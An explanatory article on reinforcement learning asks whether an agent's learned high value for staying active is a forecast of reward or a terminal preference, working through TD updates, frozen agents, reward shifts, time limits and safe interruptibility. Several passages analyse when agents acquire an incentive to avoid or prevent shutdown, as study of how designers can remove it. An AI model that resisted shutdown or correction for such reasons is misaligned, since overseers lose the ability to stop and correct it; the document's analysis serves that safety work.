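# The Learned Value of Staying Active: Reward Prediction or Terminal Preference

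## Rewards, values and the choice to stop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Many agents also learn to estimate how much reward still lies ahead in each situation. If an agent keeps receiving reward for as long as it runs, its estimates will be high for every situation in which it is still running and zero once it stops. An agent that acts on these estimates will keep running if given the choice.

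The high learned value of staying active can be read in two ways. On the first reading, training has given the agent a terminal preference for running, which means it wants to run for the sake of running. On the second, the value is a forecast of reward, and calling it a goal mistakes a prediction for a desire. Both readings fit everything the agent did while running was well rewarded, but they differ on what it would do if the reward stopped.

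The same disagreement appears in forecasts about much larger systems. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a scenario about the development of advanced AI, lists several goals that a hypothetical future system might have after training. One is to score highly on whatever the training process measures. Another is a set of proxies or "instrumentally convergent goals", meaning aims, such as staying in operation, that are useful for almost any further purpose. Both possibilities are hard to examine in a system of that size, but the underlying question also arises in an agent small enough to work out by hand, once a few terms are defined.

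### States, rewards and returns

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, sets out the standard vocabulary. Time runs in discrete steps. At step t the agent is in a state Sₜ, which describes its situation, and takes an action Aₜ from those available there. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and enters a new state Sₜ₊₁. Its policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

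Sutton and Barto treat reward as computed in the environment, outside the agent, even when the circuitry that computes it is inside the same machine. They do this because the reward defines the task, and an agent that could change it at will would have no task left.

Many tasks come in episodes, separate runs with an end, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze. Textbooks call the state at the end of an episode the "terminal state", but "stopped state" is a clearer name here because "terminal" has a second, unrelated meaning in this dispute. A running state is any state in which the agent can still act and receive reward.

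An agent that looked only at its next reward would do badly at most tasks, so the quantity it tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. At 0, only the next reward matters. At 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps from now counts about 39 per cent as much as the next one.

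The state value is the return that the agent can expect, on average, if it starts in state s and follows its policy from there:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

The action value is the same thing with the first action fixed. The agent takes action a in state s, whatever its policy would have chosen, and follows the policy afterwards:

q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

Action values are more convenient than state values for making choices because they let an agent compare actions directly (Greydanus and Olah, 2019, *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*).

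Reward and value can differ a good deal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It earns 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. Going back to the charger earns nothing, but a robot low on power may still do best to go, because a full battery leads to more cans. Value can also be lower than the immediate reward. In a grid of squares from the same chapter, with γ at 0.9 and an agent that moves at random, leaving one special square earns 10, but the value of being on that square is only 8.8, because the agent lands near an edge where it is likely to incur penalties.

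An agent has to learn these values. It estimates them, typically by adjusting each estimate toward the rewards that follow, and stores the results. A cached value is a stored estimate that the agent looks up when it acts instead of recalculating it.

Some agents choose by comparing stored action values. Others have an actor, which holds the policy π(a|s) and picks the actions, and a critic, which estimates v(s) to help train the actor. Greydanus and Olah describe the critic's role as reducing noise, since the returns from single runs vary so much. This division complicates the dispute a little, because in an actor–critic agent the high value for staying active may be stored in the critic, which never chooses actions.

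### One running state, two actions

The smallest case in which an agent can choose to stop has one running state and one stopped state. In the running state, the agent can continue, which earns a reward of 1 and keeps it there, or stop, which earns 0 and moves it permanently to the stopped state. The stopped state has a value of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

An agent that always continues collects a reward of 1 at every step, forever, so its discounted return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The agent is back in its starting state after one step, so the value v of running must also satisfy v = 1 + 0.9v, which gives v = 10 without summing the series.

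| Action | Reward | Next state | Action value if the agent always continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1 | Running | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| Stop | 0 | Stopped | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 |

The gap between the two actions is ten times the reward for any single step. An observer who saw only the last column might well interpret it as a strong attachment to staying on.

But the value of 10 depends on the reward, the discount factor and the policy, so it is not intrinsic to running. If the reward for continuing is cut to 0.1, the value of running falls to 1. With the reward back at 1, lowering γ to 0.5 reduces the value to 2. In the original environment, with the original discount factor, an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step to decide whether to continue has a running state worth only about 0.91, because it will probably stop soon.

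The 0 in the last row is a mathematical convention and does not measure how bad it is to be off. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the end of an episode as a state that leads only to itself and gives no reward, so that one formula for the return covers both tasks that end and tasks that go on forever. Any reward for ending well arrives on the step into that state. For example, a chess program that wins receives a reward of 1 on its final move, and the state after the game still has a value of 0.

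*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) also models shutdown as an action that leads with certainty to a final state, but it gives that state its own reward. Under some assignments of reward, the best policy is then to shut down. If the final state's reward is swapped with that of a state the agent could keep returning to, the best policy no longer shuts down, provided that γ is high enough. The mathematics therefore doesn't favour running over stopping in general, and the preference in the table comes from its rewards.

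### Means, ends and two senses of "terminal"

A terminal preference is a preference for something for its own sake, while an instrumental preference is for something because of what it is expected to lead to. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a man trying to get penicillin for his sister, who has pneumonia. He wants her to have the drug only because he wants her to live, and if he came to believe it would kill her, he would try just as hard to keep it from her.

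The word "terminal" has two unrelated meanings here. A terminal state is the last state in an episode, while a terminal preference is a preference for something for its own sake. An agent might have a terminal preference for reaching a terminal state, a terminal preference for never reaching one, or no terminal preferences at all. In each case, its episodes would still end in a terminal state.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference between means and ends with a simple decision procedure. It assigns a utility to each outcome, 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies, then calculates each action's expected utility by weighting those utilities by probability. If she survives with probability 0.9 with the drug and 0.3 without it, giving her the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it has 0.3. Utilities and expected utilities are both numbers, but treating one as the other is what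 he calls a "type error", like confusing wind speed with temperature. In this scheme, the 10 in the example is like the 0.9. It is a total computed from rewards, so treating it as what the agent ultimately wants would be the same error.

That argument is a good account of what the number means but a weaker prediction of what the agent will do. Yudkowsky's planner puts his car keys in his pocket because he wants chocolate from the supermarket, hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate, and takes the keys out again. The keys lose their instrumental value once he no longer believes they will help him get chocolate. An agent that only looks up cached values can't use such news to revise them. Its number for running stays at 10 until new experience lowers it, and until then the agent acts as if the reward were still there.

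Staying active is a standard example of an instrumental preference. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that for a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee, survival is useful only until the coffee is fetched. For goals of broader scope, the same reasoning applies over far longer periods. An instrumental preference can be very strong and still disappear once its purpose is gone.

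"Intrinsic" often means the same as "terminal", and Yudkowsky uses the two interchangeably. A narrower, behavioural definition is more useful for learning agents. An agent is intrinsically motivated to bring about a state if its disposition to do so no longer depends on the reward that the state once predicted. Even a habit could meet this definition. Whether a habit or a value estimate amounts to a preference is a separate philosophical question.

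Confusing means with ends can cause real harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study reward functions that a machine learns from a person's choices. A man who picks vegetables over ice cream may love vegetables, or he may dislike them and care about his health. A machine that cannot distinguish these cases will tend to credit the vegetables with reward that belongs to health. They say a learned reward function conflates reward and value when it equals (1 − β)r + βV, up to scale and a constant, where r is the true reward, V is the value under the best policy, and β is above 0 and at most 1.

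They then build a world with three states. The first gives a reward of 0 and is slow to leave. The second gives −1 and lets the agent move to the third, which gives a large reward and returns the agent to the first. An agent that optimises the true reward passes through the second state to reach the third. If the third state's reward is large enough and the first state is slow enough to leave, even a small β makes it optimal to stay in the second state forever, for a true average reward of −1, the worst possible.

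In the continue-or-stop example, the same confusion between reward and value would do no visible harm. Running gives a reward of 1 per step and has a value of 10, while the stopped state has a reward and value of 0, so reward and value rank the two states in the same order. An agent would continue whether it treated the 10 as its reward or as a forecast of reward, so watching it in its original environment, for however long, cannot show which it does.

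Even if the learned value accurately predicts reward, the agent may not want reward. Sutton and Barto's chapter seems to encourage readers to infer one from the other with its reward hypothesis, the idea that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. The hypothesis has been useful for posing problems, but it doesn't settle what a system trained on them ends up pursuing. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that what a system pursues often differs from reward. He uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that would reliably choose reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. Such an agent, trained to eat pizza, would give up the pizza to get the reward. His essay deals with methods that adjust the policy directly, without a model of the world to plan with. If he is right about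 those methods, an accurate critic can train an actor that seeks neither reward nor running for its own sake, a possibility that the original two readings leave out.

### Why it matters for shutdown

If the 10 in the example is a forecast and the agent acts on it, operators who want the agent to choose "stop" can change the reward. If each step of continuing earns −1 instead of 1, always continuing is worth −10 and stopping is worth 0, so with enough further experience the agent should learn to stop. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes a formal argument by Turner and colleagues that agents tend to avoid shutdown, partly on the grounds that feasible technical fixes would remove the threat. That objection is easier to sustain if the agent keeps running because of a reward that designers control. A terminal preference for running might not respond to the new reward at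 all. The agent could correctly predict a loss of 1 at every step and still continue because it preferred running for its own sake. Further training might still weaken the preference, but the operators could not count on a change of reward to do so, and an agent that avoided the stop action would give them few chances to try.

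## How the value of running states is learned and unlearned

In the continue-or-stop example, running is worth 10, but an agent has to learn that value from the rewards it receives. A common method is temporal-difference learning, in which the agent adjusts a stored estimate slightly after every step. The same rule raises the estimate while rewards arrive and lowers it when they stop, as long as the agent keeps applying it.

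### The temporal-difference update

Another chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, *Temporal-Difference Learning*, gives the simplest version. Let V(s) be the agent's current estimate of the state value v(s). When the agent moves from state Sₜ to state Sₜ₊₁ and receives the reward Rₜ₊₁, it updates its estimate for the state it has just left:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

The first two terms in the brackets make up the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Subtracting the old estimate from the target gives the prediction error. The error is positive if the step went better than the agent had estimated and negative if it went worse. The learning rate α sets how much of the error the agent corrects at once. At 1 the estimate moves to the target, at 0.5 it moves halfway, and at 0 it doesn't move.

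Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. The main alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, waits until the episode is over and corrects the estimate toward the actual return. Sutton and Barto compare the two with a commuter who keeps predicting how long his drive home will take. As he leaves the highway, he expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later he is behind a slow truck and expects another 10, but the drive from the highway takes 23 in total. With a learning rate of 0.5, Monte Carlo estimation raises the 15 to 19, but only once he is home. The temporal-difference rule raises it to 17.5 while he is still behind the truck, because the 10 minutes he has driven and the 10 he still expects add up to 20. The temporal-difference correction comes sooner, but it includes the error in his second prediction, which was 3 minutes too low.

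Plain Monte Carlo estimation updates values only at the end of an episode, so it would never update them for an agent that never stops, whereas the temporal-difference rule updates them at every step.

### From 0 to 10

Suppose the agent always continues and receives a reward of 1 per step, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and its estimate of the running state's value starts at 0. After the first step, the agent is back in the running state, which it still values at 0, so the target is 1, the error is 1, and the estimate rises to 0.5. On the second step, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, the error is 0.95, and the estimate rises to 0.975. The third update raises it to 1.426.

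Because the next state is always the running state itself, the update simplifies to V ← 0.95V + 0.5. This rule leaves V unchanged only when V is 10, and each update removes 5 per cent of the remaining distance to that value, so the estimate after n updates is 10(1 − 0.95ⁿ).

A learning rate of 0.5 closes only 5 per cent of the gap with each update because the target moves with the estimate. When V rises by 1, the target rises by 0.9, so the error shrinks by only 0.1. In general, each update closes a fraction α(1 − γ) of the gap. If γ were 0.99, running would be worth 100 instead of 10, but each update would close only 0.5 per cent of the gap. A higher discount factor therefore makes running more valuable, but its value takes more updates to learn and unlearn.

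Once the estimate reaches 10, the target is 1 + 9 = 10 and the error is zero, even though the reward still arrives at every step. The estimate would reach 10 from any starting value. In the textbook's version of the algorithm, the programmer may choose the initial estimates arbitrarily, except for the stopped state, which must be 0. If the estimate for running started at 50, it would fall to 10 as the agent learned. Before any learning, the 50 would be only a number the programmer had entered and would not predict reward.

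### Taking the reward away

Now suppose the designers cut the reward for continuing to 0 and change nothing else. On the next step the target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the error is −1 and the estimate falls to 9.5. The next error is −0.95, and the estimate falls to 9.025. The rule is now V ← 0.95V, so each update shrinks the estimate by 5 per cent. The estimate drops below 5 at the 14th update and below 1 at the 45th.

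| Updates | Reward 1, starting at 0 | Reward 0, learning on | Reward 0, learning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.975 | 9.025 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.426 | 8.574 | 10 |
| 14 | 5.12 | 4.88 | 10 |
| 45 | 9.01 | 0.99 | 10 |

The decline is slow because of bootstrapping. The true return is now 0, and an agent that corrected its estimate directly toward 0 with the same learning rate would have an estimate below 1 after four updates. The temporal-difference learner instead updates using the value of the next state, which is the same outdated number, so its estimate for running is still about 3.6 after 20 steps without reward. An observer who saw only those 20 steps couldn't distinguish this slow correction of a forecast from an attachment to running that had outlived the reward.

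The estimate also never quite reaches 0, so an agent with a stored value of 0 for stopping would keep choosing to continue, by an ever smaller margin. Only a negative reward would push the estimate below 0.

### Switching learning off

The last column of the table shows what happens if the designers remove the reward and also set the learning rate to 0. The prediction error on the first step is −1, as before. The update multiplies it by 0, so the estimate stays at 10 and the error is −1 on every later step.

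When the reward disappears, the learning agent and the frozen agent have the same history and the same stored estimate of 10. Afterwards, prediction errors still change the learning agent's estimate but not the frozen agent's. An estimate tracks reward only while errors can change it, so a value that stays high after the reward has gone is weak evidence of a terminal preference if nothing could have lowered it. Yet a frozen agent that acts on its estimate fits the behavioural definition of intrinsic motivation, because its disposition to keep running no longer depends on the reward. Switching off learning is enough to make the agent fit this definition, even though it learned the estimate purely as a forecast.

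This matters in practice because most deployed systems seem to be in the frozen condition. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call the usual practice "train-then-fix", in which developers train an agent, freeze it for deployment, and retrain it when its performance has dropped too far. Their examples include the backgammon program TD-Gammon, the Go program AlphaGo, and controllers for high-altitude balloons and experimental fusion reactors. They are arguing that deployed agents should keep learning, and they give examples rather than a count, but the examples include several of the field's best-known successes.

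There are exceptions. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft began matching drivers with riders using a system that updates its value estimates from live results. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool, learns from users' responses in cycles of about two hours. But its training objective counts only the reward for a single suggestion, so it has no estimate of later reward that could become outdated.

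Freezing can also be partial. Many training schedules shrink the learning rate over time, and Behdin and colleagues treat learning as ending when the rate falls to 0. A very small rate can have much the same effect. With α at 0.001 in the example, the estimate would need almost 7,000 unrewarded updates to fall from 10 to 5.

Even with fixed weights, however, a network can lower its estimate if its input contains a sign that the reward has gone and it learned in training what that sign means. The example excludes this by making the running state look the same before and after the reward disappears. Behdin and colleagues accept that a system which takes in its own recent history might adapt in this way, but they leave open whether a limited window of history is enough.

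### States the agent avoids

Even with learning switched on, the agent only corrects its estimates for the states it visits and the actions it takes. In the continue-or-stop example, if the estimate for continuing is too high, the agent continues, finds less reward than predicted and lowers the estimate. But if a run of bad luck has pushed the estimate below 0, the agent stops and collects no further rewards, so the estimate stays too low, even if running would have brought high rewards from then on.

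The same thing can happen to the value of stopping. Suppose the operators add a reward of 20 for the step into the stopped state, which makes stopping worth twice as much as running forever. An agent that always picks the action with the higher stored value will keep running, because it has stored 10 for continuing and 0 for stopping. It therefore never receives the 20 that would correct the stored value. The usual remedy is to make the agent choose at random now and then, so that it eventually tries every action. Designers may be unwilling to allow that in a deployed system, and an agent with frozen weights would learn nothing from the attempt.

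Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, propose a different remedy, which they designed for machines whose behaviour drifts as their parts wear out. At each update, their method also picks states at random, whether or not the agent has visited them, and moves their stored values a fraction η (eta) of the way toward a baseline b:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η)Q(s, a) + ηb

Here Q(s, a) is the stored estimate of an action value. If the agent never returns to a state but the method keeps sampling it, the state's values end up at b. With b at 0 and η at 0.05, a value of 10 in an abandoned state would shrink by 5 per cent each time the method sampled it, as in the third column of the table. This decline would happen whether or not the reward was still there. If the designer set b very high, the values of neglected states would rise instead, making those states attractive to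 the agent. Under this method, a stored value therefore combines what the agent has experienced with what the designer assumed about states it hasn't visited recently.

Störck and colleagues added the method to two standard algorithms and tested it in six simulated environments whose dynamics or rewards changed over time. It improved on the unmodified algorithm in all six. It also had the best average rank of the methods they compared, but the differences in rank were not statistically significant. PPO, an algorithm that learns only from fresh data, did best in three environments. The method requires a way to generate plausible states at random, which is easy for the joint angles of a robot arm but much harder for camera images.

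In one of their tests, a simulated car had to rock back and forth to climb a hill while its engine gradually weakened. An ordinary deep Q-network, which estimates action values with a neural network, came to drastically overestimate the values near the top of the hill. In a table, the old estimates would have stayed the same.

### Values that share weights

A lookup table has a separate entry for every state, so correcting one entry doesn't change the others. A neural network calculates all its estimates from the same set of weights, so correcting the estimate for one state can change the estimates for many others.

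Suppose an agent can run in two rooms, A and B, and estimates the value of each as the sum of two weights, one specific to that room and one shared weight that represents being switched on. Both estimates start at 10. The reward in room A then disappears, which gives an error of −1 there. With a learning rate of 0.25, the agent lowers both A's own weight and the shared weight by 0.25. The estimate for A falls to 9.5, and the estimate for B falls to 9.75, though the agent has learned nothing about B.

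This helps if the reward has disappeared from room B too, because the agent has started to correct its estimate for a room it hasn't entered. That partly makes up for the problem of avoided states. If B still gives the same reward, the update has introduced an error. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the term "interference" for the harmful case, in which an update erodes what the value function had already learned. Greydanus and Olah add in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* that temporal-difference learning amplifies errors from wrongly grouping states, because each bad estimate becomes part of the target for others. They also expect a network to learn during training which states belong together.

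How much updates spread in real networks is less clear. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) measured this in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*. They took the gradient for each state, which lists how strongly the estimate responds to each weight, then multiplied two states' gradients term by term and added the results. This gives 1 for rooms A and B and 2 for room A with itself, which is why B's estimate moved half as far as A's.

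They then trained networks on three Atari video games and measured how an update at one moment affected the errors at nearby moments. With temporal-difference targets, the effect was less than a tenth as large as with fixed targets. They suspect that bootstrapping is the cause. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) likewise finds that value networks trained by temporal differences update much as a lookup table would, while an update to a network trained directly as a policy changes its behaviour in other states more. If that holds generally, unlearning the value of running in one situation may do little to lower it in others.

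Small changes in value can still change what an agent does. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes "churn", unexpected changes in a network's outputs for states outside the latest training batch. According to *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), a single update to a value network playing Atari games changed the highest-valued action in about 10 per cent of states. Late in training, when performance had levelled off, the figure was still about 5 per cent. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10 per cent change would take, and the answers were about 1,000 times too high.

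These results fit with weak interference if many actions have nearly equal values, since a slight shift can then reorder them. In the continue-or-stop example, a gap of 10 between the two actions' values would protect the choice from such shifts. After 90 unrewarded updates, the gap would be only about 0.1, and an update for an unrelated state could make the agent stop for good, for a reason that had little to do with the reward for running.

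### Critics that lag behind the actor

In an actor–critic agent, the critic's estimates are supposed to describe the actor's current policy, but the actor keeps changing. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) calls this learning inherently non-stationary, since every update to the value function also changes the estimates used in its later targets. It also cites evidence that networks trained with PPO can lose some of their capacity to learn, and that this loss is associated with stronger policy shifts. A critic with this problem might keep an outdated value for running even while training continues.

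A critic's value estimates can also be out of date because its training data are old. Developers who train large language models by reinforcement learning often let some machines generate responses while others update the model, since waiting for the slowest response wastes time. The responses then come from a version of the model that is several updates old. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *BRACE* that a critic trained on these responses in the ordinary way converges to the value of the older policy. They estimated the gap between the old and new values during training and found that it was largest near the start of a response, where the most decisions still lay ahead.

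The continue-or-stop example shows how large such an error could be. If the actor has learned to always continue but the data come from an earlier policy that continued or stopped with equal probability at each step, the critic will settle at about 0.91 instead of 10. If the policies are swapped, the critic will settle at 10 even though the actor is likely to stop within a few steps. In both cases the critic is still learning, but its predictions are accurate for a policy the agent no longer follows.

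Standard corrections reweight the old data by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. Zhao and colleagues found that these corrections work badly for long responses whose only reward comes at the end. If the correction covers only a short stretch of the response, the final reward lies outside it and can affect the target only through earlier estimates. If it covers the whole response, the weights multiply together and the reward's influence almost disappears. Their method reweights a limited number of steps and then uses the actual reward. It beat the strongest alternative by 9.8 per cent on a web research test and remained stable with data 50 updates old. These results measure task performance, so they are only indirect evidence that the critic's values had become more accurate.

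## Why running is sometimes worth more than stopping

Running is worth 10 in the continue-or-stop example because of how the designers set the rewards. With different rewards or a different way of ending episodes, the same learning rule can make running worth less than stopping.

### The sign of the reward

As in the earlier shutdown example, a reward of −1 per step makes running worth −10, so the agent does better to stop.

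*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but no real computer could run. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If it assigns 0.6 to one observation and 0.3 to the only other, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it makes no more observations and takes no more actions.

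They show that, for an agent that maximises value, this is equivalent to a 0.1 chance of entering a state where the reward is always 0. That 0 follows from leaving death out of the sum, so nobody has to choose it. They then consider an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative, this agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it, provided that some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. Shifting the reward range from 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0 therefore changes death from the worst outcome to the best.

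Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was capable enough to find a way, ideally before it became dangerous, though they accept that a suicidal agent is itself a risk. The result also depends on how one interprets the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that treating it as total ignorance about what comes next is just as natural.

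An agent that has to learn its environment faces a further problem, because it can never learn from its own death. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to a safe environment and to one that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it will give the safe one a probability of about 89 per cent, even if the dangerous one is real. In the dangerous environment, with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, running forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.26, but an agent convinced it was safe would value it at 10. Agents that train over many episodes can avoid this error, because they carry their estimates from one episode to the next and can learn from each ending.

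### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose each step of running earns −0.2. Running forever is worth −2, so the agent stops. If the designers add 1 to every reward, each step of running earns 0.8 and running forever is worth 8. The step into the stopped state now earns 1, but no further reward follows, so the agent keeps running.

| Rewards | Continue forever | Stop now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
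| −0.2 per step, 0 for stopping | −2 | 0 | Stop |
| 1 added to every reward up to and including the stop | 8 | 1 | Continue |
| 1 also added for every step spent in the stopped state | 8 | 10 | Stop |

Adding 1 to every reward favours running because a longer run collects the extra 1 more times. This advantage disappears if every episode has the same length. Suppose each episode lasts five steps and the agent can either work, for −0.2 per step, or idle, for 0. Working throughout is worth −0.82 and idling is worth 0. Adding 1 to every reward raises both values by 4.10, so idling is still better by 0.82.

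*Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) shows how to shift rewards without changing the best policy when episodes vary in length. It uses an earlier result about a function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for the stopped state. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from state s to state s′ never changes which policies are best. If γ is 0.9 and Φ is −10 in the running state, a step that keeps the agent running gains 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, and a step into the stopped state gains 0 + 10 = 10. The designers can therefore add 1 to the reward for continuing as long as they add 10 to the reward for stopping, as in the last row of the table.

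De Asis and colleagues focus mainly on subtracting the average reward from every reward, which can help an agent learn from less experience. In the original example the average reward is 1, so subtracting it leaves a reward of 0 per step and running is worth 0. With their correction, the stopped state is worth −10. The agent keeps running even though its stored value for running is no longer high, because only the gap of 10 between running and stopping affects its choice.

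### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Designers can also create a survival bonus by accident. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called a discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that look like the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimated probability that an action came from the expert, two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative.

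*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows how the positive formula can reward delay. In its example, an expert moves from a first state to a second and then to a goal, which ends the episode. The agent can instead go back from the second state to the first and repeat the move before finishing. The expert never goes back, so going back earns about 0, but the agent twice collects the reward for moving to the second state. Once the discriminator has adapted to the looping agent, the move to the second state earns 0.69 and the move to the goal earns 1.10. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the direct route has a return of about 1.68 and the loop about 2.06. The loop's return is also higher with a γ of 0.99, the value the paper uses.

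One agent was trained with a discriminator that had learned nothing and gave 0.5 for every action, so the agent earned a reward of about 0.69 per step whatever it did. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, this agent reached about a third of the expert's score and beat a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned what the expert was trying to do. When the task was to move a simulated robot arm as quickly as possible, the positive reward formula failed completely, despite 600 human demonstrations.

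Their remedy is to let the discriminator learn a reward for the stopped state as well, so that it can score ending an episode by how closely that resembles what the expert did. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that this turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires extra code around each environment. The documentation for imitation, a library for learning from demonstrations, warns against variable-length episodes in general.

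*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the effect of positive rewards "survival bias" and the effect of negative rewards "termination bias". It claims that reward functions that can take either sign avoid both. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already described how one such function can still produce termination bias. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early.

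### Time limits

Many training episodes end only because a timer has run out. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that treating these timeouts as real endings can distort what an agent learns. Suppose the agent in the continue-or-stop example always continues, earning a reward of 1 per step, and the programmers reset it after every fifth step. The value it learns for running depends on whether they treat the reset as a real ending.

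| Treatment of the time limit | Learned value of running |
|---|---|
| A real ending, and the agent can't see the timer | About 3.57 |
| A real ending, and the agent can see the timer | 4.10 at the first step, falling to 1 at the last |
| A pause in training, with more reward to come | 10 |

An agent that can't see the timer gets conflicting update targets for what looks like the same state. Four times out of five, the target is 1 plus the discounted value of running, and the fifth time it is only 1. With a small learning rate, the estimate settles near the solution of V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8V, which is about 3.57.

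If the task itself lasts five steps, Pardo and colleagues recommend showing the agent how much time is left. If the limit exists only for training, they suggest using the estimated value of the last state in the update, as if the run were continuing. *Handling Time Limits*, from the Farama Foundation's documentation for a widely used library of training environments, also explains that the last state before such a limit isn't a terminal state.

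Pardo and colleagues tested both recommendations on Hopper. An agent that could see the timer learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained it some extra distance and made it fall over. It kept its balance until then because falling earlier would have meant losing future reward, and by the end almost none was left.

In one experiment on runs without a real limit, an agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. At each timeout, the updates used the value of the last state. Since no training episode was longer than 200 steps, the long runs came from this treatment of timeouts.

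A reset may not count as an ending. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) examines tasks in which rewards after a reset still matter. If stopping the agent in the original example returned it to the running state one step later, and later rewards still counted, stopping would be worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the advantage of continuing would fall from 10 to 1.

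### Interruptions during training

When operators interrupt an agent that is still learning, they can influence what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it back in. If the robot treats these interventions as part of its task, it may learn to stay inside, even though its owners would rather have it fetch boxes.

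They propose treating an interruption as an action that the operators force on the agent. Its effect on learning then depends on the update rule. In Q-learning, a common method for learning action values, the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a)

Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action A′ that the agent actually takes next:

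R + γQ(S′, A′)

Suppose that running gives a reward of 1 per step, but the operators force the agent to pause on half of all steps, chosen at random. A pause gives no reward and leaves the agent in the running state. Q-learning gives running a value of 10, as if the agent would never have to pause again. Sarsa gives it a value of 5, which is the agent's actual expected return. If both agents could switch to a task worth 6, with a reward of 0.6 at every step and no pauses, the Sarsa agent would switch and the Q-learning agent would stay. The Q-learning agent loses some return by ignoring the pauses, but it also has no incentive to avoid them. Its stored value still predicts reward, but for an environment without pauses.

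Orseau and Armstrong prove that, in the long run, such interruptions don't affect what Q-learning learns but do affect ordinary Sarsa. Their modified version, Safe Sarsa, replaces the forced action in the update with one drawn from the agent's own policy. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) reaches the same result by adding a corrective reward to Sarsa, and shows that the correction for Q-learning is always 0.

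The proofs assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out a permanent shutdown. They also require the agent to keep exploring, so operators can't interrupt it every time in a given situation from the start. If shutdown permanently ends the episode and the stopped state has its usual value of 0, Q-learning does take the risk into account. With a 0.5 chance of shutdown after each step, the value of running falls from 10 to about 1.82, and the agent would have a reason to prevent shutdown if it could.

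Designers could remove the agent's reason to prevent shutdown by handling shutdowns like training timeouts. Pardo and colleagues note that their method works for any early ending that isn't part of the environment. If the update used the value of the last running state whenever operators shut the agent down, the estimate would return to 10, and preventing shutdown would not raise it.

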